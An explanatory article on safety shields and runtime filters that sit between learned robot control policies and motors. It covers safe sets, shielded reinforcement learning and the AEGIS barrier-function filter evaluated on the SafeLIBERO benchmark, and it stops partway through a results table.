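# Safety shields and safety gates for learned robot control

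## What a safety shield does around a learned robot policy

A safety shield is a software module between a robot's control policy and its motors. The policy is the program that decides what the robot does next. The shield checks each action the policy proposes, then passes, changes or blocks it.

Most of the interest in shields concerns trained policies rather than hand-written ones, because a trained policy can complete its task and still do damage along the way. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, describes an arm that reaches for a dish and completes its task while its forearm knocks over a nearby glass. The instruction covered the dish but didn't include avoiding the glass. The same motion could injure a person whose hand was in the glass's place. In Agarwal's simulations with a moving obstacle, a policy called π0.5 completed 62.93%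 of its episodes (attempts at a task) and disturbed the obstacle in 65.62%.

### What a policy learns

Engineers train robot policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, people steer a robot through a task many times, and a neural network learns to reproduce their commands from the camera images recorded with them. In reinforcement learning, a robot, usually simulated, tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the network to increase the reward.

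Many recent policies are vision-language-action (VLA) policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. The policy in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) is typical. It takes in a view of the scene, a view from the wrist, readings of the robot's own position and a sentence, and it outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of commands that each shift and turn the gripper a little and set it open or closed. Diffusion policies produce a chunk by refining random numbers into a motion over several passes, and π0.5 uses a related method, flow matching. In Agarwal's simulations, one call to π0.5 yields ten commands, which the arm carries out at 20 per second, so it moves for half a second based on what the cameras showed at the start.

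Neither kind of training reliably teaches a robot to avoid the glass. Imitation trains the network to match the demonstrator's commands, which don't record why the demonstrator steered round the glass. Because demonstrators seldom knock things over, the network also sees few near misses and few recoveries from them. A reward for placing the dish is the same whether or not the robot knocks over the glass. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, made the general point that a policy can maximise reward without being safe, either during learning or afterwards. Even a high success rate can leave many mistakes. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day.

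Developers can make a policy safer by fine-tuning it on collision-free demonstrations. This changes the network's weights (the numbers that training sets) and adds no computation at run time, but, as Agarwal notes, the demonstrations have to represent the hazard. A shield leaves the weights unchanged and can keep the robot from hitting an obstacle that someone designates on the day of use. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety methods by whether they act on the plan, on the way the policy generates actions, or on execution, and it puts shielding under execution. Because a shield works on the commanded motion, developers can also add one to a policy that has already had safety training. Roboticists have usually wanted such an outer layer, and *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić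 and Scassellati, 2026) attributes this to unpredictable environments, imperfect sensing, and small deviations that compound.

### The control loop and the parts of a shield

Without a shield, a robot runs in a repeating loop in which sensors measure the state of the robot and its surroundings, the policy proposes an action, and the motors carry it out. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) puts the shield just before the motors. The shield takes the current state x and the policy's proposed action u_des, and outputs the action the motors receive, u_act. This action must keep the system within its safety constraints and, subject to that, be as close to u_des as possible. The shield doesn't use the policy's internals, so engineers can swap the policy without verifying the shield again, and a bigger network does not make the check harder.

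Control theorists usually divide a safety shield into three components. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) lists a fallback policy, a monitor that judges the proposed action, and an intervention scheme that overrides it. This list assumes that someone has already specified what counts as harm and that the robot knows where things are. On a real table, both require work, so it is more useful to count four parts: a specification of harm, an estimate of the current state, a rule for judging an action, and a fallback.

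Harm is hard to specify because a robot has to touch the things it manipulates. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, requires the gripper to touch the object named in the instruction, but may count a violation if that object then touches a protected neighbour. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses constraints expressed in words. If the constraint is to avoid the wine bottle, pushing another object into the bottle also counts as a failure. Agarwal's much cruder specification requires the arm to stay out of an ellipsoid around one obstacle. This suits a glass that the robot doesn't need to touch, but would be useless for the dish.

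The state estimate has to cover both the robot and the obstacle. Joint sensors give the arm's position well enough, but the obstacle's position comes from cameras, with errors and delays. A shield that acts on a wrong estimate can itself cause an accident. Hobbs and colleagues mention an automatic ground-avoidance system for aircraft that, after a navigation fault, could in principle roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers added integrity checks to prevent this. Some experiments avoid the problem by using oracle perception, which takes exact object positions from the simulator. A deployed robot would not have these.

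The shield then applies a rule. One example in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) measures the stopping margin, the room that would remain if the robot started braking now. If the margin is below a threshold, the shield blends the policy's command with a braking command in a fixed ratio. Other rules simulate an escape manoeuvre to check whether it would still work, or use a barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of a permitted region.

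The fallback is what the robot does when the shield rejects an action. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared several fallbacks while keeping the judging rule and its margin fixed. Retreating from the hazard preserved substantially more task success than holding still. Small corrections that stayed close to the policy's command left considerably more hazard and brought no measurable gain in task success, probably because they kept the payload at the edge of the forbidden region. Some shields have no real fallback. When Agarwal's program finds no action that meets its constraints, it logs the event and executes the policy's original command.

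Most of the time a shield should pass the action unchanged. A filter intervenes by altering the action, while a gate accepts or rejects an instruction, plan or action as it stands. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* looks for the smallest change that keeps the gripper clear of every obstacle, and makes an emergency stop if no such change exists. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) makes a related distinction between projecting an action onto a safe one and replacing it outright. Hobbs and colleagues describe the trade-off. Outright replacement is simple, but near the safety boundary control can switch back and forth between policy and fallback, which makes the motion abrupt and wears the actuators. Searching for the nearest safe action gives smoother motion but takes more computation. The intervention rate, the share of time steps or chunks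 at which the shield changes or refuses something, can be high in either case. Agarwal's filter corrected about a quarter of all control steps.

### Failure set and safe set

The failure set contains the states that are themselves harmful, such as the forearm touching the glass. A shield that only checked whether the next action leads into the failure set would often act too late, because moving objects take time to stop. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. The safe set excludes such states because it contains only those from which some sequence of actions avoids the failure set forever.

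The car's stopping distance determines the boundary. At speed v towards the wall and with maximum braking a, the car needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so at distance d from the wall its state is safe when v² ≤ 2ad. Two metres from the wall, with maximum braking of one metre per second squared, the highest safe speed is two metres per second. At three metres per second, the car is still outside the failure set, but even full braking can't stop it from entering.

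Hobbs and colleagues use this to build a rule with a guarantee. Engineers first choose a set of harmless states and a fallback that keeps the system in the set from any state in it. At each step, the shield predicts the state the proposed action would lead to. If that state is in the set, the shield passes the action; otherwise, it runs the fallback. A robot that starts in the set therefore never leaves it, however poor the policy, because at every step either the passed action or the fallback keeps it inside.

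The shield's guarantee depends on correct predictions, so it lapses when a real robot departs far from its model. For complex machines, the largest safe set is generally too hard to compute, so engineers settle for a smaller one, or they test each state by simulating the fallback from it and checking that it reaches a known safe condition, such as standing still. Both methods can forbid states that are in fact safe. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out that a weak fallback also forces the shield to intervene often and confines the system to a smaller set. For example, a robot that can only brake gently has to start slowing down earlier than one that can also swerve.

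### Simplex, runtime assurance and shielding

The arrangement is older than VLA policies. Lui Sha published "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" in 2001, and Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as an architecture that switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one. In this Simplex architecture, an unverified advanced controller normally runs the machine, and a decision module switches to a simpler baseline controller when safety is at risk. Engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller beforehand, so the machine stays under proper control even if the advanced controller has bugs, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017).

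The safe set determines when to switch to the backup controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives a common method. Designers take the set of states from which the backup can recover and shrink it by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long a time step lasts. The switch happens once the machine is outside the smaller set. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues later showed, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), that checks at run time can replace advance verification of even the backup. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the backup only proposes escape trajectories, and if it fails to produce a good new one, the machine follows the last one that passed the check.

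Hobbs and colleagues call the wider family of such methods runtime assurance. Their first example is from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This ranking makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot said in a study that a single false pull-up would probably lead them to do so. A robot shield that keeps interrupting useful work risks being switched off for the same reason.

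Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning and called it a shield. They wrote the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen, and derived the shield from that requirement. Their shield can act before the learner and give it a list of safe actions, or act after the learner and correct only the actions that would violate the requirement. *Follow the STARs* (2025) traces the concept further back, to monitoring computer programs as they run and to the formal supervision of control software.

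### Research shields and certified safety functions

A research shield differs from the protective systems that a factory buys. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on automatic protection working correctly. A certified safety function covers the whole chain from sensor through logic to motor. Its developers identify the hazards, decide how much risk the function must remove, work out how likely the function is to fail dangerously, and submit the result to an independent body under a standard such as IEC 61508 or ISO 13849.

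The evidence for a research shield is usually a count of collisions. Agarwal says that the mathematical guarantee assumes a stationary obstacle, exact geometry and ideal execution, and that the fall in collisions is an empirical result because the deployed system relaxes all three assumptions. Kim and colleagues note that empirical evidence, unlike a formal proof or a statistical bound, gives no assurance about rare cases outside the test. The reported failure rates are also far from those certifiers work with. Agarwal's shielded arm still disturbed the obstacle in 27.27% of episodes with moving obstacles, whereas commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" at around one in a billion flight hours.

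A shield may also not be independent enough of the policy it checks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, holds that a separate checker is effective only if its constraints are valid, it meets its timing requirements, and its failure modes are sufficiently independent of the controller's. In Agarwal's physical trials, the policy and the shield share one external camera and run on the same computer, so a single fault could disable both.

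The fallback also depends on the machine. Cutting the power is a reasonable last resort for a bench-mounted arm with brakes that hold its joints. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so it falls over when the power is cut, perhaps onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that an international standards project approved in May 2025, ISO 25785-1, is writing safety rules for industrial mobile robots of this kind, with publication planned for about May 2028.

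### The four outcomes of an episode

Agarwal ran the plain π0.5 policy through 1,600 simulated episodes with a stationary obstacle. Each episode had one of four outcomes, depending on whether the policy completed the task and whether it violated a safety requirement. Subtracting the published rates from one another gives the share of each outcome.

| | No safety violation | Safety violation |
|---|---|---|
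| Task completed | Safe success: 15.06% | Unsafe success: 44.94% |
| Task not completed | Safe failure: 1.50% | Unsafe failure: 38.50% |

The simulation records a violation when the obstacle moves more than a millimetre. This threshold is strict, but the median displacement was 147.7 millimetres, so most violations were real knocks.

The policy disturbed the obstacle in three quarters of its successes, which a plain success rate of 60% does not show. Unsafe successes also occur on hardware. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) found 4 among 26 successes in a 40-episode pilot on a small physical arm. In one of them, a box of butter turned in the gripper's fingers and another object was displaced, but the butter still ended up in the right place.

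A collision rate can also mislead, because it does not distinguish safe successes, in which the robot completes the task without a collision, from safe failures, in which it avoids a collision but does not complete the task. When Agarwal put a shield over the gripper, wrist and forearm, safe successes rose substantially, to 52.88%, but safe failures also rose, from 1.50% to 21.94%. Part of the protection therefore came from episodes in which the arm avoided the obstacle but never finished the task. A shield that blocked every command would have a collision rate of zero, but all 1,600 episodes would be safe failures.

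## Shields that act while a robot is learning

Early in training, a reinforcement learner tries actions almost at random, so a physical arm that learns this way will hit things long before its policy is good enough to deploy. A shield can prevent these collisions by checking every action during training as well as afterwards. But it also changes the experience the learner trains on, so the final policy may perform worse or may need the shield to stay safe. Imitation learning largely avoids collisions during training, because the network learns from recorded motions without moving the robot.

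### From a written rule to a list of permitted actions

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues needs two inputs. The first is a safety rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. A rule for a robot cell could be that whenever a person enters, the arm stays still until the person has left. The second is an abstract model of the world, with a finite number of states and the possible results of each action. The model includes only what matters to the rule, which here would be whether the arm is moving and whether anyone is in the cell, but not what the arm is holding.

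A program first turns the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the history one step at a time and enters a failure state once the history breaks the rule. This is possible for any safety rule because a violation always shows within a finite number of steps (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). The program then pairs the automaton's states with those of the world model, so that each combined state holds the present situation and whatever the rule requires the robot to remember.

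Next, the program solves a game on the combined states. The robot chooses an action, and the environment, as its opponent, chooses any result that the model allows. The robot wins if play never reaches a failure state. The program finds the winning states, which are those from which the robot can win whatever the environment does. In each winning state, the shield permits only the actions that are certain to lead to a winning state. The program does all this before training starts, so during training the shield only has to look up the current state.

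*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes the original version, in which the learner ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If none of them is safe, the shield picks a safe action at random. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates the method's two guarantees. The shield keeps any policy out of the bad states, and it never alters the actions of a policy that is already safe. Both guarantees hold only to the extent that the model is accurate. The method suits only small, discrete environments because the time to build the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states.

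### A cart that must be able to stop

A cart moves along a line of cells towards a wall. Its speed is a whole number of cells per step, from 0 to 4. At each step it can brake (lower its speed by one), hold its speed or accelerate (raise it by one), and it then moves forward by the new speed. The state consists of the speed and the number of free cells between the cart and the wall. The cart crashes if its new speed is greater than the number of free cells.

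To solve the game, the program starts with all the states where the cart hasn't crashed and removes those where every action causes a crash. At speed 2 with no free cells, for example, even braking moves the cart one cell, into the wall. On the second pass, the program removes the states where every action leads either to a crash or to a state it has already removed. It repeats this until a pass removes nothing. For each speed, the table gives the numbers of free cells at which the program removes the state.

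| Speed | First pass | Second pass | Third pass | Safe with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | none | none | none | any number |
| 2 | 0 | none | none | 1 or more |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 2 | none | 3 or more |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 | 6 or more |

The fourth pass removes nothing, so the program stops. A cart at speed v needs v(v−1)/2 free cells. At speed 4 it needs six, because it covers three cells, then two, then one while braking. This formula is the grid version of the car's stopping distance in the previous section.

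The table determines which actions the shield permits. Suppose the cart has speed 2 and three free cells. Braking leaves it at speed 1 with two free cells, and holding leaves it at speed 2 with one. Both states are safe. Accelerating takes it to speed 3 with no free cells, which makes a crash certain at the next step. The shield therefore permits braking and holding but blocks acceleration.

### When the outcome of an action is uncertain

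Now suppose the brakes fail on one attempt in ten and leave the speed unchanged. In the game, the environment can make the brakes fail every time, so the program eventually removes every state in which the cart is moving. The shield then allows the cart only to stand still. Heck and colleagues identify this as the weakness of classical shields, which block any action that has even a tiny probability of leading to a bad state.

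A common remedy is to accept a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents tempestpy, a Python library that computes shields and connects them to standard training software. In tempestpy, the risk of an action is the probability of a violation if the robot takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is no higher than a chosen threshold, or the least risky action if there are none. When the faulty cart starts from rest with two free cells, it crashes only if the brakes fail twice in a row, so the risk is 0.01. With three free cells, the risk is 0.001. Lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore keeps the cart one cell further from the wall.

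Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. A robot that takes a hundred actions, each with a separate 1% chance of an accident, has a 63% chance of at least one. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can, in general, limit the total risk of a run without interfering with some safe policy. Their proof amounts to an example in which a coin toss sends the robot into one of two rooms. Each room offers a harmless action and one that always causes an accident, and the limit on the chance of an accident is 50%. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, whichever room it is. The shield observes only the room that the robot has entered, so to leave both of these policies alone, it must permit the harmful action in both rooms. But then it also permits a policy that takes the harmful action in both rooms, which always causes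 an accident.

The alternative method starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then adds other actions one at a time, keeping each only if the worst policy the shield would permit stays within the limit on the probability of reaching a bad state. In a simulated drone delivery task with a 20% limit, an agent that ignored safety had a 24% probability of reaching a bad state. The classical shield cut this to zero but allowed only 21% of the agent's actions. A shield built from logged choices allowed 66% and brought the probability to the 20% limit. The agents had already finished training, so the experiment did not test the shields during learning.

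These calculations also require known probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate them by sampling every action in a simulator, up to 20,000 times in each state, and compute a confidence interval for each outcome. Their shield assumes the worst values within those intervals. They compared it with a shield that uses the estimates without the intervals, on Pac-Man, media-streaming and grid-world tasks. With small or moderate samples, the shield without intervals often missed the required safety level, although its agents earned high rewards. The cautious shield met the level, but its agents earned low rewards until the samples grew, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man the smallest samples were too small to build it. The evaluations used only 15 episodes, so the assurance against rare violations comes from the proof, which holds with 95% confidence.

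### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to handle unsafe actions. Masking removes them before the policy chooses. Replacement lets the policy choose, then swaps an unsafe choice for a safe action, which can be random or come from a fail-safe controller. Projection also acts after the choice, but uses the safe action closest to the one the policy chose.

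The cart at speed 2 with three free cells shows the difference. Suppose the policy would brake with probability 0.2, hold with probability 0.3 and accelerate with probability 0.5. The interventions then lead to these probabilities of execution:

| | Brake | Hold | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Masking | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
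| Replacement by braking | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Projection | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

Masking keeps the policy's relative preferences among the safe actions, but the shield has to identify every safe action. This is easy for the cart's three actions and much harder for an arm, whose commands vary continuously. Krasowski and colleagues proposed a continuous version that maps the full range of commands into a smaller box of safe ones. This works poorly when the safe commands don't form a box. Replacement is simpler because the shield has to find only one safe action.

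Projection needs an optimiser and a way to measure the distance between actions. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could leave the optimiser without a solution, so they needed a backup. Projection also tends to put the action on the border of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step. Small corrections probably had a similar drawback in the battery-recycling experiments.

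### Which action the learner records

After each step, a reinforcement learner stores the state, action, reward and next state, and trains on these records. When a shield overrides the policy, the learner could store either the proposed action or the one carried out. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating a cart, but the shield makes it hold its speed. If the learner stores "accelerate", the record pairs the policy's choice with the reward and next state that resulted from holding speed. Storing "hold" matches what the cart did, but the policy didn't choose that action.

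Whether to train on the executed action depends on the algorithm. Off-policy algorithms can do so because they can learn from actions chosen by another policy. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), assume that the current policy generated the data, so executed actions can distort their updates. Krasowski and colleagues also cite a 2020 analysis in which Gros and colleagues argued that policy-gradient methods need the projection inside the gradient calculation to learn stably, but they consider it unclear whether this correction matters in practice.

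A third option is to store the proposed action and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the shield corrects it. Without the penalty, proposing to accelerate gets the same reward as proposing to hold, because the cart holds either way. The penalty lowers the reward for the unsafe proposal, so training moves the policy towards actions that the shield would allow. With projection, the penalty can also grow with the size of the correction. Krasowski and colleagues warn that because the penalty is part of the reward, a learner may exploit it in ways its designers didn't intend.

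### The 2022 benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared these options on two simulated balancing tasks: keeping a pendulum upright, and holding a two-dimensional quadrotor at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They trained five learners (TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions) and ran each configuration with ten random seeds. All the shields used the same precomputed safe set, so the comparison isolates the effect of the type of intervention.

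The shielded learners never violated the safety constraints, while the unshielded ones did so during training, even after their rewards had levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacement with random safe actions earned more reward on average than masking or projection and intervened less. For both replacement and projection, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and these learners outperformed the unshielded average. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, especially for PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because replacement moves the action further from what the policy would have chosen.

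These results are weak evidence about robot arms. The benchmark dates from 2022 and has no manipulation task. The shield receives the full state directly, which is two variables for the pendulum and six for the quadrotor, whereas an arm's controller has to estimate where objects are from camera images. The survey covers 47 works on provably safe reinforcement learning, but only three concern manipulation, and two of those include physical experiments. On an arm, replacement may well do no better than projection, because a random safe action could ruin a grasp.

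### Whether a shield lowers final performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) disputes the common assumption among researchers that a shield during training makes the final policy worse by preventing the learner from exploring freely. Its theorem concerns a perfect filter, which passes every action that is certain to keep the system in the largest possible safe set and replaces every other action with one that is. The learner treats the filter as part of its environment.

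The theorem has three parts. First, the system never leaves the safe set during training. Second, an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one. Third, the resulting policy, run through the same filter, achieves as much reward in the limit as the best safe policy. The third part holds because the filter turns every proposed action into a safe one and keeps every safe action available, so the filtered learner can produce exactly the behaviour that safe policies can.

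The comparison is with the best safe policy, not the best policy overall. If an arm's fastest route to the dish goes through the glass, even a perfect filter will slow it down. The theorem also gives no bound on how long training takes. It assumes that training starts inside the safe set, rewards are bounded, and the environment's dynamics and the filter don't change over time.

The most demanding assumption is that the filter is perfect. According to Oh and colleagues, computing the safe set exactly doesn't scale beyond six continuous state variables. If a more cautious filter blocks an action that the best safe behaviour requires, the learner can't find that behaviour, and the theorem doesn't apply.

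Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to drive to a goal between pillars in one task and circle as fast as possible inside a square wall in the other. Both filters relied on a neural network trained to estimate safety. One used the network's estimate directly. The other simulated each proposed action and passed it only if the car could still stop safely afterwards. They compared these filters with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected penalty for violations, and with plain SAC, both without a filter. They ran each method with five seeds.

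The simulating filter had no violations in either task. The filter that used the estimate directly had some, though fewer than the unfiltered learners. Final rewards under both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered learners, and on the circling task the simulating filter gave the highest reward and the fastest learning. Oh and colleagues think this is because high speed near the wall causes many crashes, and with the filter the learner doesn't waste training on them.

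However, the plain SAC learner also had some incentive to avoid violations, because its episodes ended at the first one and it lost all later reward. The experiment therefore doesn't compare the filtered policies with one that could gain reward from unsafe behaviour. A parked car is also an unusually easy fallback, whereas an arm that stops in the path of a moving person may still be in the way.

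Pranger and Könighofer obtained similar results in two grid worlds, averaging five training runs per setting. In the first, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. The shielded agents reached high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava, while the unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In the second, an adversary patrols the grid. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture reliably. This shield already contained the adversary's possible moves, so part of the shielded agent's advantage came from information that the unshielded agent had to discover.

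A shield doesn't have to lower final performance, and can improve it in tasks with many early crashes. But it can hurt performance if it blocks too many safe actions, as the cautious shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did with small samples, or if it doesn't suit the learning rule. In the quadrotor benchmark, for example, projection did much worse than replacement when the learner recorded its proposed actions without a penalty.

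### Taking the shield away

A policy trained behind a shield may be unsafe without it. For example, a policy might propose acceleration at every step when the cart is at speed 2 with three free cells before the wall. A shield that replaces each unsafe proposal with the nearest safe action makes the cart hold its speed, then brake twice, stopping in the last free cell. If the task is to stop there, the policy earns full reward, and nothing in its training discourages it from proposing acceleration. Without the shield, the same policy hits the wall on the second step.

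The theorem of Oh and colleagues allows for such policies because it applies to the policy and filter together. They recommend deploying a policy with the filter it trained with, and they report no runs without the filter.

Krasowski and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how much trained policies rely on a shield. They ran trained pendulum policies for 30 episodes with the shield still on and counted its corrections. For PPO with discrete actions and projection, the shield corrected 28% of steps when the learner had recorded executed actions during training. The rate was zero to two decimal places when the learner had recorded its proposed actions and been penalized for corrections. The penalized policy would probably have behaved much the same in those episodes without a shield, while the other clearly relied on it. The test can't show how either policy would respond to an unfamiliar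 disturbance.

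## AEGIS, a barrier-function filter for vision-language-action policies

The lookup-table shields of the previous section don't suit a robot arm that works among changing objects. In December 2025, a group based mainly at Tsinghua University released AEGIS, a filter for this setting. It estimates the position of one hazard from camera images and limits how fast the gripper may approach it. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS as the first system to combine control barrier functions with a VLA policy.

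### A speed limit that shrinks with the gap

Let h be the gap between the gripper and the hazard. Its rate of change, dh/dt, is negative while the gripper approaches. The barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. In words, the approach speed may not exceed α times the gap. AEGIS uses α = 10 per second, so at a gap of 20 mm the cap is 200 mm/s, and the filter trims a command of 300 mm/s straight at the hazard to 200. At 5 mm the cap is 50 mm/s. At 100 mm it is a full metre per second, which a tabletop arm seldom reaches, so the filter rarely acts at that distance.

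The fastest approach that the condition allows is dh/dt = −αh, which gives h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt). With α = 10, the gap shrinks by 63% every tenth of a second but never reaches zero. Any other permitted motion leaves a gap at least as large, so a gripper that starts clear of the hazard stays clear. Control theorists call such a set of clear positions forward invariant. Unlike the earlier car example, the condition has no term for braking distance, because AEGIS assumes that the gripper reaches any commanded velocity instantly.

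Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, give the general definition, citing a 2017 paper by their co-author Aaron Ames and others. In that definition, h can be any smooth function that is positive in the safe states and has a nonzero slope at their edge, and any increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero can replace αh. If the hazard moves, dh/dt also includes its motion. When a hazard 20 mm away approaches at 250 mm/s, the gripper must retreat at 50 mm/s or more.

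### The nearest permitted command

AEGIS corrects commands by projection. Let u_vla be the velocity that the policy commands and n the direction from the gripper to the hazard, so that n·u is the approach speed of a command u. The filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_vla‖² subject to n·u ≤ αh

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. With a single constraint, the filter passes the policy's command if it already satisfies the constraint. Otherwise, the filter subtracts the excess approach speed and leaves the rest. Suppose the policy commands 300 mm/s towards the hazard and 150 mm/s sideways, again at a gap of 20 mm. The filter reduces the approach speed to 200 mm/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. As the gap closes, it reduces the approach speed further, so the gripper curves round the obstacle.

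If the policy's command has no sideways component, the filter only slows it, because adding sideways motion would take the result further from the original command. The gripper then slowly approaches the hazard and stays there until the policy outputs a different command. Such deadlocks cause some safe failures.

Because grippers and obstacles have volume, AEGIS encloses each of them in an ellipsoid. It constructs a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid and defines h as the distance from this plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. If h is positive, the plane lies between the two ellipsoids, so they can't overlap. A badly tilted plane understates the true gap and would slow the arm needlessly, so the filter also turns the plane as the gripper moves. The full version corrects the gripper's rotation as well as its translation, since turning a wide gripper can also close the gap.

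### When the guarantee holds

The theorem of Hu and colleagues states that the gripper never touches the hazard. The barrier condition keeps the ellipsoids around the gripper and the hazard apart, so whatever is inside them stays apart too. This holds only if AEGIS has picked the right object and each ellipsoid encloses its whole body. The gripper can still hit a handle that sticks out of the hazard's ellipsoid.

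The gripper must also start with a positive gap. If the ellipsoids overlap at the start, h is negative, and the condition requires the gripper to move away from the object. The filter can recover from an overlap this way, but the gripper may already have struck the object.

A third assumption is that the quadratic program always has a solution. It does for a stationary hazard, because keeping the arm still gives dh/dt = 0, which satisfies the condition whenever h is zero or more. There can be no solution when a moving hazard would require the arm to retreat faster than its top speed, or when two hazards close in from opposite sides and the arm can't satisfy the conditions for both.

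Finally, the proof assumes continuous control and exact motion. In the simulator, AEGIS corrects the command 20 times a second, and the arm holds each command for 50 milliseconds. At 200 mm/s the gripper covers 10 mm in that time, leaving 10 mm of the 20 mm gap, whereas continuous correction would leave 12.1 mm. The gap still can't reach zero in one step, but with α above 20 per second it could, and the arm could go through the hazard between two corrections. The low-level controller also follows commands with some error, which isn't included in the model.

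### From an instruction to an ellipsoid

AEGIS first uses a vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, to identify the obstacle to avoid, because a filter that treated every object as a hazard would stop the robot from grasping anything. The model receives the instruction, a camera image and a prompt to name the single most critical obstacle by colour and type, preferably from a given list. A typical answer is "Red milk carton".

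Grounding DINO, which detects objects from a written description, then draws boxes around candidates in the image, and AEGIS keeps the box with the highest confidence. AEGIS uses depth readings to convert the pixels in that box into 3D points, and a second camera behind the scene adds points from the far side. It deletes points outside the workspace, discards the 20% farthest from the centre, and keeps the largest remaining cluster. It then fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains every point in this cluster.

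The 20% cut removes stray readings, but it can also remove real parts of a tall or thin object, such as the neck of a bottle. The ellipsoid then encloses only the surviving points, not the whole obstacle, which violates the theorem's first assumption. Hu and colleagues list this among the causes of the remaining collisions, along with identifying the wrong object and misjudging an object's position. Collisions also remain because the filter guards only the gripper, so the forearm can still hit things.

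All this happens once, at the start of an episode. During the motion, only the quadratic program runs. It takes 0.356 milliseconds per step on a desktop graphics processor, less than 2% of the control cycle.

### The SafeLIBERO benchmark

Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO to test the filter because the arm rarely meets an obstacle in LIBERO, an existing set of simulated tabletop tasks. They took 16 tasks, four from each of LIBERO's suites. In the Spatial tasks, the arm picks up a black bowl from various places, and in the Object tasks, it puts a named grocery item in a basket. The Goal tasks give different instructions in the same scene, such as to put the bowl on the stove. The Long tasks chain two steps, such as putting two items in the basket.

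Each task has two versions. An added obstacle is near the target object at Level I and in the path of the motion at Level II. The benchmark has 32 scenarios with 50 random layouts each, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The time limit is 300 steps (15 seconds), or 550 steps for the Long suite. A collision doesn't end the episode.

The collision criterion, which Agarwal took from the released code, is a one-millimetre displacement of the designated obstacle, measured by adding its shifts along the three axes. Touching the obstacle without moving it doesn't count, nor does knocking over another object. This suits a filter that guards against one hazard. *WBAG* (2026), a later filter for the whole arm, instead tests for displacement across the scene.

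### AEGIS against the plain policy

Hu and colleagues applied AEGIS to π0.5 in two settings. In one, the policy and filter controlled only the gripper's position, and in the other they also controlled its rotation.

| | Collision-free episodes | Tasks completed | Mean steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy, position only | 18.7% | 50.9% | 278.2 |
| With AEGIS, position only | 77.9% | 68.1% | 262.3 |
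| Plain policy, full control | 17.1% | 57.8% | 260.8 |
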